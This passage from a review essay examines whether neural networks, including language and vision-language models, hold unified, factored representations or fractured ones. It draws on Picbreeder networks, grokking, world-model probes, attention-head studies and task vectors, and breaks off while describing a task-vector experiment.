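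Symmetry, however, is at least approximately present in the pixels, and the trained networks still failed to use it. This objection therefore weakens the evidence for fracture less than it weakens the evidence for entanglement.

There may also be no single right way to factor. Lehman and Stanley point out that between −1 and 1, the function |*x*| matches part of a repeating triangle wave. A network that encoded the wave would be just as unified, but its natural variations might change the frequency instead of the slope. Which representation is better depends on what changes someone later wants to make.

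Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. They also cite an older experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm worked towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no people choosing images along the way. It produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that aiming at a fixed target causes the problem, and that gradient descent might do better under other pressures.

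Two later papers give some support to that. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the more independent, as it shares no authors with the original work. The researchers kept the evolved wiring, randomised the other weights and trained with gradient descent, which gave partly symmetric neurons, though only with the right settings. They also tried pruning neurons that had nearly the same activation pattern as another in their layer, removing one, retraining the network and repeating the process. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and left noticeably more symmetric patterns.

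Do and colleagues scored each network by changing one weight at a time and using a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights scored zero on all three pictures. Do and colleagues' method scored above zero on all three, but only within a narrow range of depths, and its weakest setting scored only 0.05 on the skull. The score is rough because a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes, so a robust network can score well without being well organised.

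In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the butterfly experiment and again found irregular, asymmetric neurons after ordinary training. They then trained a second, small network to compress the first network's activity through a bottleneck, and penalised the first network when the compression failed. Their best runs produced visibly more symmetric neurons but a slightly worse butterfly. Other random starting points gave less tidy results.

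Lehman and Stanley tested whether a network's representation affects how much it forgets. They took networks that already fitted a whole function or picture and repeatedly trained them on only part of it, first towards a variation and then back again. After many rounds, they checked the untouched part. Unified factored networks forgot substantially less than conventionally trained ones. The advantage depended on small steps in a direction that suited the representation, and a large enough jump in slope broke even the hand-built network for |*x*|. Lehman and Stanley both also worked on the original hypothesis and the paper by Sheppard and colleagues, so this part of the literature is as closely knit as the work on belief geometry.

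### From a picture to a language model

Kumar and colleagues extend the argument from these networks to large models by analogy. A Picbreeder picture shows the network's output for every possible input, so they compare it to the whole behaviour of a language model. If a network can get every pixel right while its internal representation is fractured and entangled, then a language model's good answers don't show that its representations are well organised either.

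Kumar and colleagues add a reason to expect fracture in language models. Calculus needs arithmetic, but pretraining covers both at once. While the model's arithmetic is still poor, gradient descent may build a separate, makeshift arithmetic for calculus problems, and nothing later forces the two to merge. They expect the damage to be worst where training data are sparse, including at the frontiers of research.

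Their behavioural examples come from models that OpenAI has since replaced. GPT-3 added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly in all three trials, but every time it added 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but failed to do the same with the words of a sentence. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

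These failures have other explanations. When GPT-4o replaced "I" with "You", it also changed the next word, "am", which was no longer grammatical. Replacing numbers in a list doesn't create this problem. Kumar and colleagues take the extra change as a hint that grammar and instruction-following are entangled, but GPT-4o could equally have a single replacement procedure that competes with a strong tendency to write fluent sentences.

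A bigger problem is that behaviour can hardly count against the hypothesis. GPT-4 added the animals correctly, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that its methods of adding had merged into one. But they also warn that better coverage could hide the same fracture. Both are possible, and only evidence from inside the model can show which is right.

Proponents of this view cite evidence from trained transformers. One study of a transformer trained on the board game Othello found a large collection of narrow rules, such as one that applies only when squares B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4. Other researchers found that language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb that each cover a limited range. These findings are good evidence that models compute in a fractured way, but less clearly evidence about how they store the results, because many narrow rules can together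 produce an orderly representation. Other work had found the state of the Othello board encoded in the same kind of model's activations.

### Why patchwork might be the default

In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, the philosopher David Freeborn proposes a more general version of the argument, the fractured understanding hypothesis, which holds that deep-learning systems typically handle a domain with disconnected parts that each work locally. He attributes this to how networks are trained. Large networks have enough capacity to fit data piece by piece, and can even memorise random labels. Gradient descent makes small adjustments, which tend to reach local fixes before general rules. Once these parts together fit the training data, the objective creates no further pressure to reorganise them.

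In Freeborn's view, unification happens when something favours simpler solutions and the domain has a simple rule. His example is modular arithmetic, where a small transformer first memorises its training problems and much later suddenly starts solving new ones. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. In one well-studied case, the final network adds by composing rotations and uses this method for every pair of numbers.

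Networks can leave the memorising state without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but it can take much longer. Sheppard and colleagues trained transformers on division modulo 97, and all eight runs with neither weight decay nor any other added penalty eventually generalised, after a median of 1.255 million steps. With weight decay the median was 98,000 steps, and adding the fastest version of their compression penalty cut it to 8,000. Freeborn's claim that a network without weight decay memorises indefinitely is therefore too strong. At least on this task, patchwork is a slow phase rather than a permanent state. These results don't show whether a large model trains for long enough to leave that phase on every topic.

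The speed-up doesn't show that the penalty works by factoring. A compressing network with random, frozen weights still cut the time by more than half in two of the four versions, so some of the gain may come just from pushing activations into fewer dimensions. Modular arithmetic also has one rule and no obvious independent parts, so grokking is a case of unification and provides little evidence about entanglement.

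### Adding new knowledge

If a model has one good representation of a domain, a new fact learned in one context should be available in the others. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) tested this with a world of 5,075 real cities. The training data contained only code numbers for cities and the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities or whether two line segments cross, without any coordinates. A transformer trained on all seven tasks nevertheless developed an internal map, visible in the main directions of its activations.

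Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and trained the model further on questions about them, using one task at a time and mixing in the old data to prevent forgetting. When the model learned the new cities through questions about angles, it could use them to a significant degree in all the other tasks, but when it learned them through questions about distance, it could use them only for distance. When Park trained the model on several tasks together, some tasks, which Park calls divergent, made it worse at integrating the new cities.

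Park suspects that either the representation is fractured, or it is good but gradient descent fails to update it correctly. The same pretrained model integrated the cities well when it learned them through angles, so the update must matter too.

In the best-known test of this kind, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on sequences of positions from ten million simulated solar systems. The model predicted orbits extremely well (*R*² above 0.9999). Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether it was more like Johannes Kepler, who could predict orbits from their geometric shapes, or Isaac Newton, whose laws explained the orbits and also applied to other problems.

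They trained the model further to output the gravitational force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system. Its predictions were poor, though a model that already encoded masses, distances and velocities in a usable way should need few examples. They then trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples. All five formulas were different and wrong, and three didn't include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

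That comparison somewhat favors the second model. The path of a light planet barely depends on its own mass, while the force on it is proportional to that mass, so the orbits may not contain everything needed to compute the force. But it is hard to see how this alone would produce laws of gravity that leave out distance.

A reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), attributes the failure to the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as separate tokens, so the network started with no information about which bins were close together in space. The reply reports that transformers do learn the Newtonian model when a few general assumptions are built in, including that space is smooth and that recent positions matter most. This fits Freeborn's view that unification is conditional. The orbit result is therefore a poor guide to what transformers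 in general can learn, but it still shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a reusable law.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. They gave each board position a random label, trained the models further on a few examples, and checked whether different boards got different predictions. A transformer pretrained on Othello games scored 0.62 on this measure, where 1 is perfect, while one with no pretraining scored 0.84. The pretrained models tended to make similar predictions for different boards that allow the same next moves. This seems to conflict with Ray and colleagues' finding that small transformers encode more than the next token requires, but that finding concerns what a linear map can read from the activations, rather than what a model builds on when it learns something new.

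### Tests in language models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Picbreeder comparison in a language model, and it is hard to see how anyone could at present, because it requires a second network with the same behaviour whose internal structure is known and well organised. This is why Do and colleagues left transformers out of their study.

Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that the indirect evidence is mixed. Several groups have found that language models represent counts, days of the week and colours along smooth, simple curves or surfaces in activation space, which looks like good organisation. But Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which GPT-5's performance at following instructions fell by 18.3% when researchers changed prompts in ways that didn't affect their meaning. That drop is behavioural evidence, so it has the same weakness as the chicken and thumb examples.

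Sheppard and colleagues suggest that both findings could be right because representations depend on how much training data covers a topic. Days of the week are very common in text, so a model would have had ample data to learn a unified representation of them, while its representations of rarer subjects might remain fractured. If so, a single model could be factored on some topics and fractured on others, and a study of colours or weekdays would be weak evidence about the rest.

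## Perception: visual attributes, and their separation from reasoning

Images have attributes, such as colour and shape, that a large model might represent separately. Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, also let experimenters test whether perception is separate from reasoning, by changing the question while keeping the picture fixed. However, developers usually build these models from vision and language parts that they trained separately, so any separation may come from the design rather than emerge with scale.

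### Directions for colour and shape

In two open models of seven and eight billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, looked for directions that stand for single colours and shapes. They drew simple images of two or three objects, each with one of six colours and one of six shapes. To find the direction for red, they averaged the activations for all red objects and subtracted the average for all objects:

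*v*_red = mean(*h* | red) − mean(*h*).

Red objects come in every shape, so the contribution of shape should mostly cancel. The averages came from 1,000 images shown without any text.

Song and colleagues then put a prompt before each image, either "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" or the same sentence with "color". They measured how far each object's activations extended along the directions for its own shape and colour, compared with a prompt that only described the objects. The shape prompt made the activations extend further along the shape direction and barely changed them along the colour direction, and the colour prompt did the opposite.

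So the model can strengthen one attribute without strengthening the other. This is more informative than a successful probe, because the change comes from the model's own processing. But it doesn't prove that colour and shape have separate subspaces, since this kind of averaging would produce a direction for red even in a joint code. A more decisive test would be to check whether a red-to-blue edit derived from squares also works on circles.

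Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, tested four newer models, two sizes each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on four kinds of visual judgment. The models had to name the colour of an outlined object, choose the side with more dots, locate one object relative to another and identify a partly hidden shape. Without writing out any reasoning, each model averaged between 87% and 91%, compared with 31% for guessing. All four scored at least 98% on colour, but 72% to 87% on comparing dots and 73% to 81% on hidden shapes.

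Linear probes on the averaged activations of the image tokens recovered the correct answers at several layers. Control probes that used only the question stayed near chance, except on hidden shapes, where the list of options partly revealed the answer. To check whether the models use this information, Xu and colleagues took pairs of images that differ only in the relevant feature and copied all the image-token activations at one layer from one run into the other. In early and middle layers, this shifted the model towards the other image's answer more often than a control swap did. The effect was less consistent at the last layer tested, although probes could still recover some answers in late layers.

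These swaps show that the answer depends on what the image tokens encode. They can't show that colour has its own subspace, because each swap replaces the whole image representation and the two pictures differ only in colour. The measure also records only how often the scores move in the right direction, not how often the answer changes.

### Counting red circles

Xu and colleagues then combined the judgments by asking which side of a divided scene has more red circles when some of the shapes are partly hidden. Average accuracy without written reasoning fell to 58.6%, where guessing gives 50%. A stricter score, which counts a matched pair only if the model gets both images right, averaged 21.0%. The smaller Gemma model got 52% of the images right but only 7% of the pairs, which implies that it gave the same answer for both images in about 90% of the pairs, even though the correct side differed.

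A factored code that had lost the link between colour and shape would fail in roughly this way. But the same models almost always named the colour of an outlined object correctly, so they can link a colour to an object when the object is marked. Ordinary errors may also add up, because the combined task requires both comparing dots and identifying hidden shapes. The models chose the wrong side in about one in five dot comparisons and misidentified hidden shapes slightly more often.

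Written reasoning raised the average pair score to 61.8%. The larger Gemma model gained the least on pairs and lost three points of accuracy on single images, though 42% of its runs reached the length limit without a final answer. Before the models reasoned, probes couldn't consistently read the combined answer from the activations, but by the end of the reasoning they could, with high accuracy in all four models. When Xu and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, it could often already give the correct answer.

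These models therefore seem to make the individual judgments in one pass and combine them over many tokens of text. This separates perception from reasoning in time, but it doesn't show whether the two use different subspaces, because anything the model writes about the picture becomes input to its later steps.

### Separate heads for visual skills

Several groups have looked for skills that depend on different attention heads. Each transformer layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head gathers information from some tokens and adds it to the residual stream of others. If counting and judging distance depend on different heads, a researcher could disable one skill and leave the other intact. But this would not show that the two skills use separate subspaces of the network's activations, because different heads can write to overlapping subspaces.

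Li and Li (2026), in *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models*, studied counting, position, size comparison and distance comparison in three models with roughly four to eight billion parameters. For each image, they made an altered version with a different correct answer. They replaced one attention head's output on the original image with its output on the altered one, and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the new answer. For each skill, they selected the heads that mattered more for it than for any other skill, and tested each group of heads on held-out questions.

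The researchers measure an effect as the percentage of answers that change when they disturb the selected heads, minus the percentage that change when they disturb randomly chosen heads. Their separability score is the effect on the target skill minus the largest effect on any other skill. Averaged over the four skills, the score was 28.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL, 32.6 for Qwen3-VL and 20.0 for Gemma 4. Counting in Qwen3-VL reached 54 points. Position did worst in the two newer models, where switching off or reversing the position heads harmed some other skill more than position.

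For comparison, Li and Li also took the 20 heads that mattered most for each skill in Qwen2.5-VL, without checking what else those heads did. The score was then −4.7. The most important heads are apparently shared between skills, so the separate groups are real but appear only when heads are selected for being separate. This matters because the larger claim is about how a network organises most of its work, not only whether it contains a few separate parts.

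Many of these heads also depended on the answer format. Heads selected with written-out options, such as "4 people", scored 40.1 on questions of that form but only 6.7 when the options were letters. Changing the pictures from photographs to cartoons or oil paintings hardly affected the score. Li and Li reduced this dependence on format by selecting heads with both kinds of options, but a head that seems to be for counting may be partly for producing a certain kind of answer.

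On questions that needed two skills, disturbing the heads for both usually did more harm than disturbing the heads for either one plus an equal number of random heads. Questions about distance and size were an exception to the separation. In all three models, the heads for counting and position mattered at least as much on these questions as the heads for distance and size. All four skills concern space or quantity in an image, so these results do not compare perception with abstract reasoning.

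### Heads for seeing and heads for reasoning

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) made that comparison directly in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*. They used GPT-4.1 to split 1,409 questions about images into 5,744 smaller ones, and people checked the results. Each smaller question got one of eight labels. Three of the labels concern vision, including recognising colours and shapes, and whole objects. The other five include recalling facts, mathematics, inference and decision-making.

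Jiang and colleagues trained a linear probe on each attention head for each label, in six models from three families. Each probe's task was to distinguish the head's activity on questions with that label, such as mathematics, from its activity on the other questions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of the heads reached 90% accuracy on any of the labels. The best heads for mathematics were spread through the network, while those for inference were more common in the higher layers.

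They then took the top 10% of heads for each label and scaled their outputs to almost zero. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on low-level vision was 71% with random heads suppressed and 13% with the selected heads suppressed. Inference fell from 85% to 1%, and mathematics from 66% to 0%. Other models lost less accuracy. In InternVL3-8B, for example, low-level vision fell from 92% to 69%.

Suppressing the heads for one label usually harmed performance on that label more than suppressing the heads for another label did, which is better evidence for separation than scores near zero. For instance, suppressing mathematics heads caused arithmetic errors but left visual recognition largely intact. Scores near zero show that the selected heads are important, but suppressing them may have broken the model as a whole.

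Suppressing perception did impair reasoning. When Jiang and colleagues suppressed the low-level vision heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and let it work through a chain of smaller questions, only 27% of the mathematics answers it had previously got right were still correct. This could be because perception supplies the inputs to reasoning, so the model had to build on its own earlier mistakes, or because the two share heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the selected heads served more than one function.

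Three features of the study may make the heads look more specialised than they are. First, each probe received the average output of all the heads in the layer as well as its own head's output, so a high score can't be attributed to that head alone. Second, the activations came from tokens in the model's answers. Mathematics answers are often numbers and colour answers are often colour words, so a probe could learn to recognise the type of answer. Jiang and colleagues found no systematic differences in how the questions were phrased, but this doesn't rule out differences in the answers, and Li and Li's results on answer formats make the concern more serious. Third, the vision heads attended mainly to image tokens and several language heads attended mainly to text, so the heads may be divided partly by type of input.

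Jiang and colleagues also write that suppression caused a significant drop in every model on existing benchmarks, but their results were less consistent than that. On 200 questions from OK-VQA, which combines images with general knowledge, suppressing the object-recognition heads cut the score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 54% to 7%, but no other model lost more than three points and two improved slightly. Suppressing mathematics heads on a visual arithmetic benchmark took Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 94% to zero and InternVL3-8B from 93% to 13%, while the 7B Qwen model fell only from 70% to 59%. Heads that are indispensable on the questions used to find them can evidently matter much less on other benchmarks.

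### Separation by construction

Even if these heads divide neatly, training the combined model may not be the reason. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a small adapter converts the image encoder's output into a form that the language model can take in. Developers normally train the encoder on images and the language model on text before connecting them, so some separation between visual and linguistic information exists before the combined model has learnt anything.

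Each token in a language model can draw only on earlier tokens, and the picture usually comes before the question, so the question cannot affect the activations at the image tokens. Swapping "name the colour" for "predict what happens" therefore leaves the codes for red and for cube unchanged at those tokens. The model passes one of the main tests for separation between perception and task, but only because of the order of its input.

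The built-in division also differs from the claimed one because it separates pictures from text, not perception from reasoning. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin and colleagues found that vision-language models use different circuits (sets of internal components) for the same task depending on whether the input is an image or text. If a model had one module for reasoning and another for perception, we'd expect counting to end in the same circuit for both kinds of input. The different circuits suggest that the model has partly duplicated its reasoning for each kind, much like the separate makeshift arithmetics that Kumar and colleagues expect. The duplication is incomplete, since work that Song and colleagues cite, including the Nikankin paper, also finds that visual and linguistic representations become partly aligned.

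### When the question comes first

Text can influence the image tokens only when it comes before the picture in the input. Liu and colleagues put the text first in LLaVA-OneVision 7B and measured how well the image representations inside the language model supported tasks such as outlining objects. For night-time pictures of motorways, a sentence naming the conditions raised the score from 63.4 to 68.2, while one naming the wrong conditions lowered it to 62.1. On the other tasks, the correct text helped by less than one point. The text therefore changes the image representations, but its effect on their quality is mostly small.

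Song and colleagues found that one of these changes consists of encoding which objects a question is about. They gave Qwen2.5-VL questions such as "How many shapes are red in the image?" before the picture, and trained probes to tell whether the question was about a given object. The probes were near chance in the early layers and did best in the middle to late layers. With prompts that set no task, including one that described every object, the probes stayed at chance in every layer.

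To test whether the model uses this information, Song and colleagues compared the activations for the same object when the question was about it and when it wasn't. The average difference is a direction that marks an object as relevant to the question. They added this direction to the activations for irrelevant objects or subtracted it from those for relevant ones. For example, if the model is asked to count green shapes and the image contains one, adding the direction to a blue cross should make it answer two. This worked in about 60% of cases for counting and in nearly all cases for yes-or-no and spatial questions, and random directions did worse.

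A direction found with one type of question usually worked with the others, although the one from spatial questions did not transfer well to counting. Directions from drawings of coloured shapes also worked on ordinary photographs. Song and colleagues rightly present their findings as evidence against the view that image tokens are a static store. But the marker itself looks fairly factored, because adding the same direction works on different objects and questions, as we'd expect if "this object matters" had its own direction.

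In later layers, the question also affects how the model represents objects' attributes. When Song and colleagues asked what was to the left of a blue square, the activations for the object on the left extended further along the directions for its own colour and shape. They changed little along the directions for colours and shapes absent from the image. By the strict definition this is entanglement between task and perception, because changing the task changes the code for colour. But the entanglement is mild, because the question changes how strongly the model represents red, and these experiments give no sign that it changes which direction represents red. A probe for red might therefore work across tasks, while an edit of fixed size could have different effects from one task to another.

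Song and colleagues also held the activations for the relevant object constant from a given layer onward. This made the model less confident in the correct answer, even when the intervention began in the last few layers. The result shows that later processing of the object matters, but the intervention blocks every change to the object's tokens, including changes unrelated to colour or shape.

Perception and task seem to be separate in the early layers and to mix with depth. Putting the question first in the prompt barely changes the early layers, adds a movable marker in the middle layers, and changes the strength of attributes near the end. So far the evidence comes from two models of similar size, and all the attribute measurements come from synthetic drawings.

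### Visual details that never reach the answer

Other failures suggest instead that perception and reasoning are too poorly connected for the language model to get or use the visual information it needs. Liu and colleagues found that training the combined model made its image encoder worse than the original version on all six of their visual tests. Inside the language model, visual information improved over roughly the first half to two thirds of the layers, then declined. They suggest that the late layers switch to producing the text output. If so, the model doesn't keep visual information in a separate place where it stays intact through the last layer. However, the measurements cover only the vectors that attention heads copy from image tokens, so they could miss information stored elsewhere.

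They also found cases in which the information was available but the model gave the wrong answer. On 234 questions about which of two pictures matched the art style of a third, the model was wrong 46.2% of the time. In 33.3% of all questions, the model was wrong but a simple comparison of its internal image vectors gave the right answer. Random guessing would also have been right on about half of the questions the model missed, or 23% of all questions, so the 33.3% overstates how much information went unused. The amount is still considerable, and the model was right when the comparison was wrong in only 6% of questions. Ballout and colleagues found similar evidence with physically impossible videos.

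In *Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the design itself causes the loss. The encoder turns an image *x* into *z* = *f*(*x*), and the adapter turns *z* into *e* = *g*(*z*), which is all the language model receives from the image. If two images with different correct answers produce the same *e*, the language model cannot tell them apart, however much it reasons. They argue that *g* tends to give similar outputs for images with the same meaning but different geometry, because developers train it to match images with text.

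To test this, Gao and colleagues built a set of 490 images that people can read but that are hard to describe, including words hidden in scenes, distorted characters and colour-blindness plates. Fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 scored almost zero, usually even with 32 attempts. Showing three worked examples hardly helped. The researchers then trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three of the four types of image:

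| Part trained | Hidden text | Distorted characters | Colour plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model only | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Adapter only | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Image encoder only | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |

This shows that the problem lies in perception rather than reasoning, but it counts against part of Gao and colleagues' explanation. When they trained only the encoder, the unchanged adapter let through enough detail for the model to succeed, so at least on these images, the adapter did not have to destroy the information. Their mathematical argument has a related gap, because bringing two images closer together in *e* makes them harder to tell apart, but only mapping them to exactly the same point makes it impossible. They also found that shrinking the hidden-text images raised accuracy, so the untrained encoder could pick up some of the words at a smaller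 size.

The experiment also tests whether separation makes repairs easier. Gao and colleagues corrected the model's perception without changing its language part, which is one of the expected benefits of separation. However, the improvement did not carry over to tasks with a different visual style. The researchers knew where to make the repair because the encoder and language model are separate, but the encoder had no single reusable code for fine visual detail that they could correct once for every case. This looks more like fracture within perception than a factored representation.

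### Models trained on text and images together

A fairer test of whether separation emerges would train a single network on text and images from the start. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) did much of this in *Beyond Language Modeling*. Their models don't start from a pretrained language model, and they learn both to predict the next token of a text and to generate images by removing noise.

The most relevant model is a mixture of experts. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a learned router sends every token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. This model had 13.5 billion parameters and 256 experts, with 16 active for each token. Tong and colleagues trained it on one trillion tokens and then recorded which experts the router chose for text and for images.

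Most experts specialised in text, even though training penalised the router for using experts unequally. Text experts dominated the early layers, and more vision experts and mixed experts appeared in the later ones. This suggests that the model processes text and visual input separately at first and combines them later, which fits Song and colleagues' finding that mixing increases with depth in ordinary vision-language models.

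The experts divided little further within vision. The model used the same experts at every noise level when generating an image. It also used almost the same experts for generating images as for describing them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the two patterns of use at every depth. The experts therefore separated by type of input but hardly at all by task.

Separating inputs by type also seems to help the model learn. In a comparison of simpler designs, giving text and image tokens their own subnetworks reduced perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, from 15.93 to 15.13 and slightly improved image generation. Training would therefore tend to favor separation, so the routing is probably more than an accident of the architecture.

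This result still falls well short of showing that perception and reasoning separate. Text and image tokens are very different, so a router can sort them easily. The text experts process both a written description of a red cube and an argument about why it will fall, which the claim would put in different domains. All the experts also write to the same residual stream, so separate experts don't imply separate subspaces. The images in this model still passed through an encoder that others had trained and that Tong and colleagues kept fixed, so part of the separation was built in. They also trained some models on raw pixels, which were nearly as good at answering questions about images, but the analysis of experts comes from the model with the pretrained encoder.

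Tong and colleagues also tested whether varied data helps more than additional data of one type. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of plain text, video or captioned images answered such questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. In a navigation task, where the model predicts what a robot will see after a given movement, performance stopped improving noticeably once 1% of the training data came from that task. These results are compatible with the theory that many different tasks push a network towards factored representations, but variety could improve performance in other ways, and the researchers did not examine the activations in these comparisons.

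The navigation model may also show compositional generalisation. Its navigation data expressed movements as numbers written in text, yet it could follow instructions such as "get out of the shadow!" and generate a plausible sequence of views. This required combining what it had learnt about language with what it had learnt about movement. Tong and colleagues give sample sequences but no success rate. Their training data also included videos with written annotations, so it's unclear how new the combination was.

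## How models represent the task they have been given

A model has to combine the input and the task by the last token before the answer, so researchers studying how it represents the task usually look there. Most work with text alone and let the model infer the task from a few worked examples, which is called in-context learning. For instance, given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model outputs "Yellow", although the word "colour" never appears.

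### Moving a task between prompts

In 2023, two groups found that they could copy the inferred task out of one prompt and make the model perform it in another. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model compresses its examples *S* into a single vector *θ*(*S*) and then applies that vector to the query *x*. If so, its output has the form

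*f*(*x*; *θ*(*S*)),

where *θ* doesn't depend on the query and *f* doesn't use the examples directly.

Neither condition is guaranteed in an ordinary run, because the activation at the last arrow may already contain information about "corn" and later layers can still draw on the examples. Hendel and colleagues therefore ended the examples with a dummy query, such as "Plum", and stored the activation at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then gave the model a new query and an arrow, without examples, and replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with the stored one. Across 18 simple tasks, the seven models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they reached with examples. Without examples or the stored activation, the figure was only 10% to 20%.

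The inserted vector can override the examples in the prompt. In one test, the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list, but the vector came from prompts about picking the first. The model picked the first item 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged the activation at the last token over many prompts that show the same task, then added the average to the activation in a prompt without examples. Because the prompts contain different words, averaging should mostly cancel whatever is specific to one word. In GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, adding the average for the antonym task at layer 12 produced correct antonyms for 24.3% of new words.

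A more selective version works much better. Todd and colleagues ran the model on prompts whose examples had shuffled answers, so they no longer showed any rule. One attention head at a time, they replaced the head's output with its average over the intact prompts. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the right answer:

effect = *P*(right answer, head replaced) − *P*(right answer, head untouched).

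The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads (ten in GPT-J). Adding function vectors to prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters). These figures include only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out.

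The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" for various words *x*, the antonym appeared within five tokens 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Function vectors had much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they trigger later processing and don't contain the answer.

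A single edit can change the task for many different input words, as we'd expect from a factored representation. But these tests edit a different token from the input word's, at a depth where the edited token's activation may contain little information about the word. Later layers can still retrieve the word from its own token. The tests therefore don't show that task and content stay in separate subspaces once both are in the same activation.

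Averaging also removes less content than it seems to. Every prompt for the capitals task contains countries, so the average no longer identifies a particular country but still encodes that the inputs are countries. Todd and colleagues also found that function vectors often encode the vocabulary of a task's answers, although that vocabulary alone isn't enough to reproduce the vectors' effect. Better evidence would come from asking a model different questions about the same inputs.

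### The country and the question

Hong and colleagues (2025) gave language models two-step puzzles in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*. A prompt might be "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai," which the model should continue with "Beijing". The model has to get from the city to its country, and then to the country's capital, although the prompt names neither the country nor the rule. Other puzzles start from universities or landmarks, or ask for the country's calling code.

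The main experiment used Gemma-2-27B, with 20 examples per prompt. In one case, the first prompt pairs cities with their countries' capitals and ends in "Birmingham", so the answer is London. The second pairs universities with their countries' calling codes and ends in "EPFL", a Swiss university, so the answer is 41. Hong and colleagues copied the output of a few attention heads at the last token from the second run into the first. They then checked the rank of "Bern", which answers the first prompt's question for the second prompt's country. They call this the type-corrected answer.

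Patching one pair of heads in layer 24 had an especially large effect. The type-corrected answer typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands before the patch. Afterward, it ranked in the top ten at least 73% of the time and first more than 40% of the time. In four other experiments that moved activations from calling-code prompts into capital prompts, the answer reached the top ten in 59% to 69% of cases. Two of these experiments also patched a second pair of heads in layer 35.

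For the patch to produce Bern, the heads must carry the country in a form that the model can combine with a question from another prompt. If they carried the finished answer, the patch would push the model towards 41. If they carried "Switzerland's calling code" as one inseparable item, the patch would not favour Bern. The same reasoning applies to the red-to-blue edit that works on balls as well as cubes.

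Hong and colleagues considered whether the calling-code run was already close to producing "Bern", in which case the patch would simply carry over the answer. They found that the model gave almost no probability to capitals when the puzzle asked for calling codes. The heads might still carry a set of facts about Switzerland, including its capital, but that set would also be independent of the question, so it wouldn't change the conclusion much.

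Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, respond to the question. Their outputs were similar whenever the prompts called for the same kind of answer, whatever the country. This held even when the researchers shuffled the answers, so that the prompt still called for a capital but not a particular one. The outputs of the layer-24 heads were instead similar whenever the country was the same.

This is some of the best evidence that a large model keeps task and content apart, because both are present at the same token. But it doesn't show that they occupy separate subspaces, because Hong and colleagues replaced whole head outputs and did not measure whether the directions for countries overlap with those for questions. We also can't tell from the rank of "Bern" how much the patch raised "41". If it raised "41" substantially, the heads would also be carrying part of the question.

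The patch's effect depended heavily on the number of examples. With only two, the patch had little effect, and in about 30% of cases the type-corrected answer still ranked around 1,000th or lower. Yet the layer-24 heads already distinguished countries to some degree. The model seems to have a separate code for the country even when the prompt contains too few examples for the model to use it.

Hong and colleagues found a much weaker version of the same circuit in Gemma-2-2B. A few heads shifted the model towards the type-corrected answer, but by less than in the 27B model, and their outputs separated the countries less cleanly. The 2B model's accuracy ranged from 23% to 72% across the six kinds of puzzle. Hong and colleagues conjecture that larger models have more specialised parts for processing concepts, but two models from one family are weak evidence for that, especially when one of them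 can't do the task well. In the 27B model, puzzles about companies, their founders and their headquarters gave similar but weaker results.

### Tasks arranged along a line

A task can also include a number, such as "add 4". Hong and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on prompts such as "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,", where the answer is 6. For each added number *k*, they averaged the second layer's attention output over 200 prompts and treated the average as the task vector.

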